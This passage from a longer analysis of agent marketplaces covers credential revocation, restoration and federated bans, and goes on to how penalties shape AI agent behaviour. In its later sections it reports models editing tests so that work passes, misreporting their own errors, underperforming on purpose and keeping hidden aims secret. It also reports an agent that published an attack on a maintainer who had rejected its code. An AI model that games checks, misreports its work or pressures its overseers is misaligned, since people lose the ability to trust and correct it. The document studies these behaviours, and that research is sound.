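The customer was Alegeus Technologies, a healthcare company that runs employee benefits portals. heise online's *DigiCert* reported that Alegeus had sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract. The order protected only Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert gave everyone else more time after talking to browser makers and to customers who ran critical infrastructure.

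A temporary restraining order is a short-term ban that a judge can issue without hearing the other side. The judge considers four questions. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides prepared for the body that writes the Baseline Requirements, summarises Alegeus's case and some possible replies:

| Question | Alegeus's case | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Would the customer suffer harm that money could not repair? | people would lose access to healthcare accounts, and Alegeus would face penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation | none given |
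| Is the customer likely to win the case? | the contract promised valid certificates | customers must accept immediate revocation when the rules require it, and the court had not seen the whole contract |
| Who would suffer more? | DigiCert would suffer no harm and had caused the problem | none given |
| What is in the public interest? | millions of consumers would suffer, and a seven-day delay would do little harm | the public also benefits from security controls on the web |

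Alegeus had a strong claim to more time, but the court order could have set a bad precedent. If any customer could stop a revocation by going to court, a customer with a dangerous certificate could do so too. The slides list possible deterrents, such as publishing the names of offenders and seeking sanctions. These might discourage abusive lawsuits, but they would also discourage customers with good reasons to sue. A federation of marketplaces would do better to offer its own fast way to request a delay.

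DigiCert had no such procedure. It had planned to refuse every request for more time, so it had not recorded which customers might deserve an exception. When it tried to sort them on 31 July, so many customers reported exceptional circumstances that its staff could not keep up. The next day it postponed revocation for everyone who had not finished replacing their certificates. A host can avoid this by asking operators, when they register, which of their agents people depend on for urgent services.

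Many customers also missed the warning. Some took the email for phishing, and others never saw the banner in their accounts because they did not log in during the five days. Most had no software to replace certificates automatically. An operator with hundreds of agents would need a notice that its software can read and act on.

One commenter on the incident report argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before notifying anyone, so that Alegeus could not try to stop it. Someone replying to Ladd's *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (2024), a post on Mozilla's security policy list, said that outages would encourage customers to keep spares and automate replacement. Immediate revocation makes sense for a stolen key, which an attacker can use right away. But it is a harsh way to correct DigiCert's own mistake, particularly when the people who lose access to their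 healthcare accounts have no say in how Alegeus manages its certificates.

Certificate authorities also have a reason to revoke quickly even when it hurts their customers. About a month earlier, Google Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, whose many compliance failures included late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Chrome's team told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions, but that this delay alone would not lead to a penalty.

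A member of the Chrome team suggested that certificate authorities could avoid some mass revocations by using several methods to check each customer's control of a domain. If one method later turned out to be flawed, the others would still support the certificate. A marketplace could likewise record each check an operator passed at registration. If one check later proved flawed, the marketplace would revoke the credential only if the remaining checks were not enough.

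### Revocation on forged evidence

DigiCert knew that its certificates were faulty, but the security researcher Hanno Böck showed that an authority could also revoke a sound certificate because of a forgery. Authorities must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its private key leaks. In *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*, Böck (2017) tested how carefully they checked reports of leaks.

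Böck registered two domains without revealing his identity and got free test certificates for them from Symantec and Comodo, then the two largest authorities. He forged a private key for each, posted the forgeries on the text-sharing site Pastebin, and reported them along with several keys that had actually leaked.

An RSA public key includes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. A private key file contains p and q and usually repeats N. Böck forged private key files by combining the real N from each certificate with the private parts of an unrelated key. For example, using small numbers, the certificate might have N = 3,233, which is 53 × 61. The forged file would also give N as 3,233, but list the primes as 47 and 59, whose product is 2,773. Someone who compared only the two values of N would think that the certificate's private key had leaked.

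Comodo noticed that something was wrong with the key, but Symantec revoked the certificate. Böck could have made the same kind of file for anyone's website, because the RSA modulus, N, is public. He also found that most online instructions for matching a key to a certificate recommended the inadequate check.

Symantec also communicated badly with the certificate's owner, a role Böck was playing himself. It first emailed him that it could not process his order, then emailed him about a "cancellation request", and neither email mentioned a leaked key. Under his real name, Böck told Symantec that the key was faulty. When he then asked, as the owner, why he had lost the certificate, support staff still said that someone had compromised the key. Symantec later corrected its checking procedure and said it was reviewing how it communicated with certificate owners, according to Lifehacker.

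Symantec could have exposed the forgery by multiplying p by q, or by using the supposed private key to sign a random message and checking the signature against the certificate. A commenter under Böck's post proposed that anyone reporting a leaked key should have to sign the revocation request with it, and Böck replied that ACME, a protocol for managing certificates automatically, already allowed this. A marketplace should require this signature too. A valid signature proves that the reporter has the key, so the host can safely revoke the credential within minutes. Reports of fraud or misalignment can't be verified this way and need a slower process.

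### Restoring a credential or issuing a new one

Developers of agent registries have begun to define similar states for agents' credentials. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a system in which agents register their identities and abilities so that others can find them. Besides suspension and revocation, the system has a recovery state, which requires a new decision permitting what the earlier one had stopped. Restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one are different operations, and each network sets its own policy on whether an agent may get a new credential after revocation.

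In OpenAgenet, a registration credential is tied to a particular agent, a version of its description, and hashes of the documents submitted with it. Restoring the credential keeps those details the same, so contracts and ratings that refer to it still work. A new credential may cover a different version or use a different key. An agent that the host cleared should normally get its old credential back. If someone stole the key or the operator rebuilt the agent, the old credential is no longer safe or accurate, and the agent needs a new one. The host then has to link the new credential to the old record, or the agent will look like a newcomer.

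A ban in OpenAgenet can be reversed through the same channels used to impose it. Each status change carries a number, a reason and a time, and the network's nodes check that they have not missed any. Nodes must also check more than the credential's status, including the separate statuses of the agent itself and its publication, so a host that restores only the credential leaves the agent blocked.

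Network failures also tend to leave agents blocked. Xu wants a node whose information is too old to stop sensitive actions or report the agent's status as uncertain, even if its last record shows the agent as active. This protects others from an agent whose suspension has not yet reached the node. But a node that misses a restoration notice will keep blocking an agent that the host has cleared.

A shared record avoids this delay because everyone reads it directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (Li, Cai and Bai, 2026) describes a system that keeps each agent's status on a blockchain and checks it at every access request and every new log entry. A change in status takes effect after about one block, which takes seconds on many blockchains, and a reversal would be just as quick.

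The abridged code that Li and colleagues print, however, has functions to suspend and revoke a credential but none to lift a suspension. An authorised issuer can register an agent again, which overwrites the old record with an active one. This would bring back an honest agent, but it doesn't distinguish restoring a credential from issuing a new one. The printed function also doesn't check whether the agent's earlier credential was revoked.

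### Sub-agents and third parties

An agent often passes part of its authority to sub-agents, which do pieces of its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would register each agent and link it to a person or company legally responsible for it. Revoking an agent's credential would also invalidate every credential derived from it, so its sub-agents would lose their authority without separate instructions. Checkpoints at other organisations would refuse the sub-agents' requests once notified of the revocation. A checkpoint that was never notified would stop accepting the credential when it expired.

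Revoking the credentials of a main agent and all its sub-agents together is useful when an attacker controls the main agent and may have given the sub-agents instructions. It also makes a mistaken revocation more disruptive and harder to reverse. Suppose an honest purchasing agent has 30 sub-agents, each in the middle of an order. One revocation stops all 30 orders, and giving the main agent a new credential doesn't restore the sub-agents' old ones. The operator has to issue 30 more and get each supplier to accept them.

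A suspension can be easier to undo if checkpoints look up the main agent's status whenever a sub-agent makes a request. Suspending the main agent then stops the whole group, and lifting the suspension restarts it. Blycha and colleagues also allow for narrowing an agent's authority when stopping it completely would cause large losses, and for contracts that give the operator time to fix a breach before revocation takes effect.

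An operator that revokes an agent's credentials can remain legally exposed until others learn of the revocation. In common law countries, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by its deals with people who act in good faith and do not know that the authority has ended. In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man told a trader that his wife could buy on his behalf, then became insane. He had to pay for goods she bought afterwards because the trader did not know that her authority had ended.

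Blycha and colleagues want contracts to provide that a recorded revocation counts as notice to the other party. They think whether it also counts as notice to people outside those contracts depends on legislation. Their system would record when the agent's authority legally ended and when the agent actually stopped, so a court could see which deals it made in between.

A supplier that has not heard about a revocation may be able to hold the operator to a deal with the agent. The law does much less for an agent whose reinstatement goes unnoticed. Suppliers unaware of the reversal will refuse to trade with it, and they usually have no duty to do otherwise. The operator therefore needs the marketplace's contracts to require members to act on reversals.

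### Confirming that a ban took effect

Even a ban may not reach everyone who is supposed to enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied gateways, the programs through which agents reach tools such as databases. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. A sender puts a signed message in its queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
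4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent and sends back a receipt.
6. None of the agent's forbidden actions takes effect during a set period.

Only the last two stages show whether the ban worked. The first four can be identical in a case where every gateway then refuses the agent and in a case where one gateway never gets the message and lets the agent delete a file.

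To test this, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They revoked an agent's access and then replayed 225 requests to change files or database records. When everything worked, the gateways refused them all. When the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, 112 of the 225 succeeded, although that receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation. They repeated the test 30 times on each of two sets of machines and got the same result every time. The figure of 112 depends on how they divided the requests among the gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice.

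Another test used a live agent that could change its plans as it worked. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later requests. When the revocation did not reach the gateways, they allowed 344 requests, which made 145 changes to files or databases.

The proposed remedy is a program that reports a revocation as complete only when it has evidence of the last two stages. It was tested against simpler rules on eight cases, and the revocation was complete in only one. A rule that relied on a stored message accepted all eight as complete, and a rule that relied on the gateways' receipts accepted six. The program accepted only the complete one. It cannot rule out harm through an unregistered gateway or after the observation period ends.

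Liu and colleagues apply these stages only to bans, but a host could check a reversal in a similar way. A reversal is easier to confirm because one harmless request at each gateway can show that the agent has its access back, whereas confirming a ban means watching for actions that should not happen. The operator has good reason to run this test, but it needs the host to list every system the ban reached, including those where its agent has not tried to trade since.

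### Security signals between organisations

Revoking and restoring credentials is harder in a federation because no single organisation controls all the gateways. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, finds that current methods work well for agents within one organisation but may fall short across several.

The foundation's Shared Signals Framework already lets organisations send each other warnings. A company that manages logins can send other companies a signed message when it ends a user's session or suspects that someone has taken over an account. It can push the message or let them collect it, and each recipient decides how to respond.

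Two sets of messages use this framework. CAEP covers changes during a session, such as "session revoked", which needs no opposite message because an honest user can log in again. RISC covers accounts and includes both "account disabled" and "account enabled". A federation of marketplaces would need a similar pair for agents, since an excluded agent can't log in again.

Members of a network may not act on a reversal message even when one exists. Liu and colleagues also tested delivery with Keycloak, an open-source login server that supports these signals. In one test, a receiver acknowledged a revocation but did not pass it on to its gateway, so the gateway allowed all 225 requests. Keycloak correctly listed the message as delivered, which meant the receiver could not have collected it again. If the message had been a reversal, the sender's records would have shown it as delivered while the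 agent remained banned. Members therefore need both individual messages and a current list of bans to check their own records against.

### Blocked servers in the fediverse

The fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, shows what happens when many hosts can ban one another's users. People on one server can follow people on another. Most servers run Mastodon, software that lets an administrator limit another server, which hides its posts from most users, or suspend it, which cuts off all contact. Either measure applies to everyone on the other server, much like suspending everything an operator runs because of one agent.

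Many of the people affected have done nothing wrong. Anaobi Ishaku Hassan and colleagues studied servers running Pleroma, a similar program, in 2021. They rated people's posts automatically and found that the great majority of users on servers that others had rejected were not posting harmful content.

In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024), Carl Colglazier, Nathan TeBlunthuis and Aaron Shaw compared accounts affected by blocks between servers with similar accounts, before and after the servers cut contact. Accounts on the blocked servers became less active, while those on the blocking servers did not. The study found no evidence that either group's posts became more or less toxic. The blocks may still have protected people by stopping abusive messages from reaching them, even if the senders' behaviour stayed the same.

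Administrators also share lists of servers to block, which saves small communities from investigating each one. Mastodon lets them import such a list from a file. Importing a later version that leaves out a server does not remove the earlier block, so someone has to notice the change and lift the block by hand.

Lifting a block doesn't undo all of the damage. When a Mastodon administrator suspends another server, Mastodon deletes the follow relationships between the two servers' users. Newer versions tell users which connections they lost, but the users have to follow one another again. An agent might similarly return from a ban to find that its regular customers had deleted it from their lists of approved suppliers.

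The comparison with agents is closest when a federation bans a whole marketplace or operator. Losing followers is a different harm from losing income, so these studies can't show how much an honest operator would lose.

### When 20 members copy a ban and 14 reverse it

Suppose the example marketplace belongs to a federation with 20 other members. An honest agent earns $240 a day in its home marketplace and $20 a day in each of the others. The host excludes the agent by mistake, and all 20 members copy the ban. When the host admits the mistake, it sends every member a reversal, but only 14 process it.

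| Stage | Who blocks the agent | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| After the ban | the host and 20 members | $640 |
| After the reversal | 6 members | $120 |
| If the other members copy the ban again | 20 members | $400 |

The six remaining bans cost the operator $87,600 over two years, half as much as a two-year exclusion from its home marketplace. The host may consider the case closed, since its own records are correct.

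The last row can happen if members automatically copy any ban that at least five others enforce. Six members still enforce this one, so the other 14 will copy it again at their next update. All 20 members then ban the agent because of a decision the host has withdrawn. To prevent this, each copy should carry the original decision's reference number, and members should count all copies of one decision as a single ban. Once the host withdraws the decision, the count falls to zero.

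Sending the reversal again helps if the six members missed it because of a network fault. If each attempt has a 30% chance of failing, a second attempt would leave about two members with the ban, and a third would leave fewer than one on average. Repetition doesn't help if the six have no software for processing reversals. If anyone can download the ban list, the host may not know who copied the ban, so it should require members to register before receiving its bans.

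Expiry dates deal with members that never respond. If every copied ban lapses after seven days unless the host renews it, the six bans end within a week and cost the operator at most $840. The host has to keep renewing justified bans, but software can do this, sending 1,800 renewals a week for 90 bad agents and 20 members. The main risk is that a long failure of the host's systems would let all 90 agents back in, so members could extend existing bans for a few days if they cannot reach the host.

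Members also have to decide which measures to copy. If they all banned every agent that the host's monitor flagged, the 198 honest agents among those flagged would together lose $79,200 a day outside their home marketplace. Copying a one-day suspension after one flag may still be reasonable, for the same reason as in the home marketplace, as long as the suspension ends automatically. Members should not copy an exclusion until the host has made a finding and the operator has had a chance to appeal. The message should state which measure the host took, so that nobody mistakes a suspicion for a finding.

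The federation can require in its rules that members process reversals as quickly as bans, and it can stop sending bans to members that do not. If a member wants to keep an agent out on its own evidence after the host has cleared the agent, the ban is the member's own decision, and the member owes the operator notice, reasons and an appeal.

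## How the rules change what agents do

Rules about suspensions and appeals may change how agents behave before anyone flags them. The calculations so far assume that whoever controls an agent weighs the gain from cheating against the penalty. That describes many operators fairly well, but it may not describe the agent itself, which may not remember its last suspension or benefit from the money it earns.

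### How a penalty reaches an agent

A penalty can affect an agent through its model's training, through text the model reads while it works, or through its operator.

A marketplace host has little control over how agents are trained. Banning an agent doesn't change its model's weights, so the ban can affect only a later version of the model, and only if the developer learns of the case and trains on it.

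The host can more easily show the agent rules and warnings, but their effects are uneven. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models 20 small programming tasks. Each had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said the task would be accepted when every test passed. In half the runs, they added that a human auditor would review every file change.

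| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The notice clearly reduced cheating in only two models. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, which excluded Kimi and Gemini, its overall effect could have been due to chance. The notice raised the share of cheating runs in which DeepSeek reasoned about detection from 18% to 53%, and Qwen's share from 17% to 62%, but neither model cheated noticeably less. In one run, Qwen reasoned that a human auditor would understand why it had edited the test.

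A threat of shutdown had no visible effect on the three models that cheated in the original runs. Telling them that they had repeatedly failed and been criticised raised their cheating rate from 68% to 86%. Ozer and Nti had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a host that writes an agent's past offences into the agent's instructions could make it cheat more.

A clear rule worked much better. Ozer and Nti added a passage telling the agent that the specification took priority, that it should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs with this passage, whereas five of them had cheated in 88% of their matching runs without it. A written ban on collusion, by contrast, made little difference in the *Institutional AI* market experiment. One likely reason is that the programming rule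 settled a conflict between two instructions and gave the agent an honest way to finish, while obeying the collusion ban meant giving up profit.

A past suspension cannot deter an agent that has no memory unless the record of it is in the agent's context. For such agents, the host should state the rules in full at the start of every session.

Memory can also make repeated cheating more likely. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played series of ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a setting where they could find the hidden answer. Three of the five models tested sometimes cheated, often only after several games. Once one of them had cheated, it almost always cheated again, perhaps partly because it now knew where the answer was. An agent that returns from a suspension with its memory intact may likewise remember how to cheat better than it remembers the penalty.

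The rules most dependably influence the operator, who loses $240 for each day the agent is suspended and can change its instructions or replace its model. The operator may also help the agent get around the next block.

### Penalties in proportion

If a host excludes agents for every offence, an operator that has committed a small offence has little reason to avoid a large one. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and might as well take $5,000. He calls the extra penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence.

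Suppose the marketplace host catches half of all offences and excludes the agent for any offence it catches. Exclusion costs the operator 40 days' trade, or $9,600. An agent sells the same hours twice by mistake. If its operator now also cheats a customer out of $3,000, the chance of exclusion rises from 50% to 75%. This adds $2,400 to the expected loss, which is less than the $3,000 gained, so the fraud pays. If the host instead fines the operator $200 for the double sale and excludes only for fraud, the fraud adds a 50% chance of losing $9,600. The added expected loss is then $4,800, so the fraud no longer pays.

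Stigler also thinks heavy penalties for first offences are usually unnecessary, because a first offender may have acted almost by accident. A longer record gives a better estimate of how likely someone is to offend again.

In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) model an authority that watches all levels of a harmful activity equally closely, as a monitor that reads every message would, but can punish them at different rates. They find that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should go unpunished. A marketplace could accept a few late deliveries or badly formatted invoices without a penalty, while still recording them in case they form a pattern.

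These arguments are about people who compare consequences. They apply to operators, but they apply to agents only to the extent that the agents know the scale of penalties and plan around it.

### A worked example of graduated sanctions

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) shows how penalties that grow with each offence can change a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine how long each spends in jail. If both cooperate, each serves one year. If both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does, so both defect and serve two years instead of the one they would have served by both cooperating.

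Harré adds a count, k, of each player's defections. A player that defects serves an extra λk years, where λ sets the severity. Defecting otherwise shortens the player's sentence by one year, so it lengthens the sentence overall once λk exceeds one. In the table, λ is 0.4 and k counts only earlier defections.

| Earlier defections | Extra years for defecting | Sentence for defecting, if the other cooperates | Sentence for defecting, if the other defects |
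|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

A player that cooperates serves one year in the first case and three in the second. From the fourth defection on, cooperating is better in both cases.

Harré expects agents that plan ahead to avoid even early defections, because these raise later penalties. But a player serves the extra years only if it defects again. A player that can stop after its third defection saves 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 years in total and never faces the higher penalty. If it can then return under a new name with its counter at zero, it can repeat this. A higher λ closes this loophole but punishes accidental defections more harshly. The counter also ignores the size of an offence, which favours a few large frauds over many small ones.

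Harré suggests that old defections could fade from the counter. Without fading, an honest player that defects by accident in 2% of rounds would have about 20 defections after 1,000 rounds, and the next would carry a penalty of eight extra years. But fading also lets a dishonest player time its offences. If the counter drops by one after every ten clean rounds, a player that has reached three can wait for it to fall to two, defect at a small profit, and repeat this indefinitely. False flags make it even harder to decide whether defections should fade, because they raise the counter just as real offences do unless the host removes them.

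The example is a calculation, and Harré did not test it on language models. Because the host keeps the counter, an agent without memory could still respond to it, but only if the host shows the agent its current penalty before the agent acts.

### Honest agents that play safe

An honest operator can avoid suspensions by telling its agent to do nothing unusual. Suppose a purchasing agent finds 40 new suppliers that would save its operator $30 in total, but paying them all at once has a 20% chance of triggering a flag. If a flag leads to a full day's suspension, which costs $240, the expected loss is $48 and a sensible operator will keep its old suppliers. If a flag only blocks payments to new accounts for a day, which costs about $48, the expected loss is about $9.60 and the operator will switch.

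This kind of caution is hard to see in the monitor's statistics. When honest agents stop making unusual payments, bad agents make a larger share of those that remain, so the monitor's precision rises even as the marketplace gets worse at finding new suppliers. A host can check for this by comparing the number of first-time trades before and after changing the monitor.

There is little experimental evidence on whether language models themselves become overcautious. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, the two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. Half of those runs included the auditor notice, so the notice did not deter them from submitting work that failed a test. But the tasks did not test whether the models would avoid a useful action that merely looked suspicious.

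The people who run the monitor respond to incentives too. Stigler criticised enforcement agencies for justifying their budgets by how much they did. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, reported inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles in the 1966 financial year. A monitoring team that reports only how many agents it has removed has a similar reason to flag too many.

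Stigler would also have the state reimburse the defence costs of people it charges and then acquits, as it pays for land it takes. If the marketplace host compensated the 198 honest operators in a round of flags for one day of full suspension, it would owe $47,520. That cost would give the host a reason to buy a better monitor or use milder measures.

### Leniency for owning up

Operators often know about faults that the monitor has missed. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of letting offenders report themselves. The authority does not have to find them, and they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

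Operators will report their own offences only if the penalty is lower than the expected penalty for staying silent. If the host catches half of all offences and exclusion costs $9,600, silence costs $4,800 on average. A 19-day suspension costing $4,560 is then just low enough, and it makes offending only slightly cheaper than before. If the host catches only one offence in ten, the penalty after a self-report has to be below $960, or less than four days' suspension. A full amnesty would let an operator cheat, report it and keep the money, so the host should at least require repayment. An operator whose agent was compromised gained nothing and needs no penalty.

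OpenAI has tested a form of leniency on models themselves. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. A separate model rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

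In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so if the model broke instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead.

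OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. When asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model labelled sentences "(12)" or "(18)" even when the count was wrong. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares expected rewards to explain why a model that cheats might still confess honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating has the higher expected reward. The model could also try to fool the grader of its confession, but it can easily show how it cheated, and an honest confession is easy to check. If that grader accepts honest confessions more than half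 of the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than lying. The paper compares this to a tip line that rewards offenders for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the offence.

Unlike the experiments, a marketplace cannot let offenders keep their gains, so the results do not show what a model would do if it learned that admissions lead to suspension. An operator could also choose a model that was not trained to confess, or delete confessions before the host reads them.

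Later results are mixed. A follow-up by Barak and colleagues found that further training generally made the model more likely to state that its misconduct had broken an instruction. But confessions appeared to get worse on one test that gave the model a reason to score badly on purpose. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting that it did so to avoid the consequences of a high score, so a host would not learn the agent's motive.

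Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual errors when asked. They then gave it a hidden aim, such as booking flights on one airline despite higher prices, and told it to keep the aim secret. The original model always denied having such an aim, while the retrained one admitted it almost every time and falsely admitted one at most 1% of the time when it had none. The retrained model was just as likely as the original to carry out the hidden aim. Asking whether it had done harm worked worst, partly because some aims were undesirable but not obviously harmful, so a host should ask an agent what instructions it was given instead of whether it behaved badly. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the training also makes models give more wrong answers to questions like those used in training.

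Without such training, honesty varies widely between models. Ozer and Nti examined 467 runs in which agents cheated. Agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of these runs, but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30%. No rule punished them for admitting it, although the instructions did make acceptance depend on passing every test. Kimi K3 gave a clear explanation in 70 of 83 cheating runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a temperature converter that turned 100°C into 210°F and described the error as the tests' "calibration expectation". When the instructions made it acceptable to report the conflict, agents did so in 279 of 280 runs.

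Confessions may also become less reliable as models improve. In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong expects them to work while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed. A false claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the original work. A host can use confessions to find faults, but it should not clear an agent just because the agent didn't confess.

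### Rewards for naming others

Leniency becomes risky when it also rewards an operator for accusing someone else. Suppose the host pays $50 for each accusation it upholds, and wrongly upholds one fabricated accusation in five. Each fabricated accusation then earns $10 on average, plus the value of any customers the accuser takes from its rival. Software can send 1,000 of them a day at almost no cost. Fines help only when the host can prove that an accusation was fabricated.

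Offering a lighter penalty for naming accomplices also tempts operators to make false accusations, and an operator already in trouble has less to lose by lying. It is safer to reduce the penalty only for what operators disclose about their own agents. Accusations against others should earn credit only if the host can verify them.

### Two agents that complained in public

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, according to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI wrote it, as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes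 About AI Generated Article*.

The operator later came forward in an anonymous statement, which is reproduced in Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing the word "not". The operator had usually answered the agent's messages in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, which also served as its memory, so it may have written some of those lines itself.

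Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent had worked continuously for 59 hours, and it produced long posts faster than a person could have written them. But nobody outside had its full logs, and nobody can verify the operator's account. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack. Even if no human ordered the attack, a human had written or accepted instructions that made a combative reply more likely.

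The agent that Wikipedia blocked in March reacted more mildly at first. *Being Flagged* (tom, 2026), posted the day after editors flagged the agent's articles, described the warning as reasonable. Five days later, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) called the block "fair" but objected to questions about who was behind the account and to an editor twice posting text designed to trigger Claude's safety features. The Wikipedian noticed that the post left out the agent's own complaint against that editor. In it, the agent had cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment and asked uninvolved editors to take the matter further on its behalf. After the complaint, administrators stopped the agent from editing even its own talk page.

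According to the agent, its operator, Bryan Jacobs, set a general direction and the agent chose which articles to write. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), which falls short of admitting that he directed the protest. But tom-assistant, in *Tom's Blog*, lists a rule that Jacobs reviews every post after a wait of 24 to 48 hours. If the rule was already in force, he approved the complaint before it appeared. The Wikipedian also reports signs that Jacobs changed the agent's code after the editor's first attempt to stop it succeeded and before the second attempt failed.

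The blog's waiting rule cites the matplotlib attack as a reason to avoid "reactive posting". One agent's misconduct therefore led to stricter rules for another, even though no ban or fine required them.

Both agents already had blogs before their disputes, and both cases involve people refusing an agent's contributions, not a marketplace cutting off its income. Two cases are too few to show how agents usually react, but they do suggest two precautions. The host can issue decisions under its own name so that an agent has no individual reviewer to attack, while keeping the reviewer's identity on file for an appeal. It should also treat public complaints differently from harassment. An agent that criticises a ban may be right, and if the host counts criticism as further evidence of fault, operators will learn not to report mistakes.

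### Whether a way back encourages cooperation

If excluded operators have an assured route back, they risk losing it by failing to cooperate. Without one, they have no reason to repair the agent, hand over its logs or admit other faults. Salib and Goldstein make a similar argument about AI systems that expect to be shut down. Ozer and Nti's results offer some indirect support. They found that the threat of shutdown did not reduce cheating, but instructions that gave agents an acceptable way to report a problem did.

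The opposing view is that letting removed agents return mainly helps those whose behaviour the penalty has not changed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents that cheated once almost always cheated again. An agent's promises are weak evidence of reform. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the programming runs. A misaligned agent that plans ahead could also behave well until its probation ends.

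The two sides disagree mainly about what controls the agent's conduct. If the operator controls it and cares about future income, the prospect of the agent's return can encourage the operator to fix the problem properly. But if the problem lies in the model and nobody has changed the model, guaranteeing the agent's return only gives it another chance to misbehave.

In the marketplace, a supervised return that goes wrong costs about $4,800, the same as leaving an undetected bad agent connected for one day. Letting agents return therefore pays for itself if it prevents at least one such day for each extra failed return, for example because operators report faults sooner. No experiment, including the one in *Institutional AI*, has measured this ratio.

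If a host publishes its conditions for return, as in a governance graph, operators know what returning requires, even though some agents may not meet those conditions. A misaligned agent can then return only after its operator has changed something and the host has tested the result.
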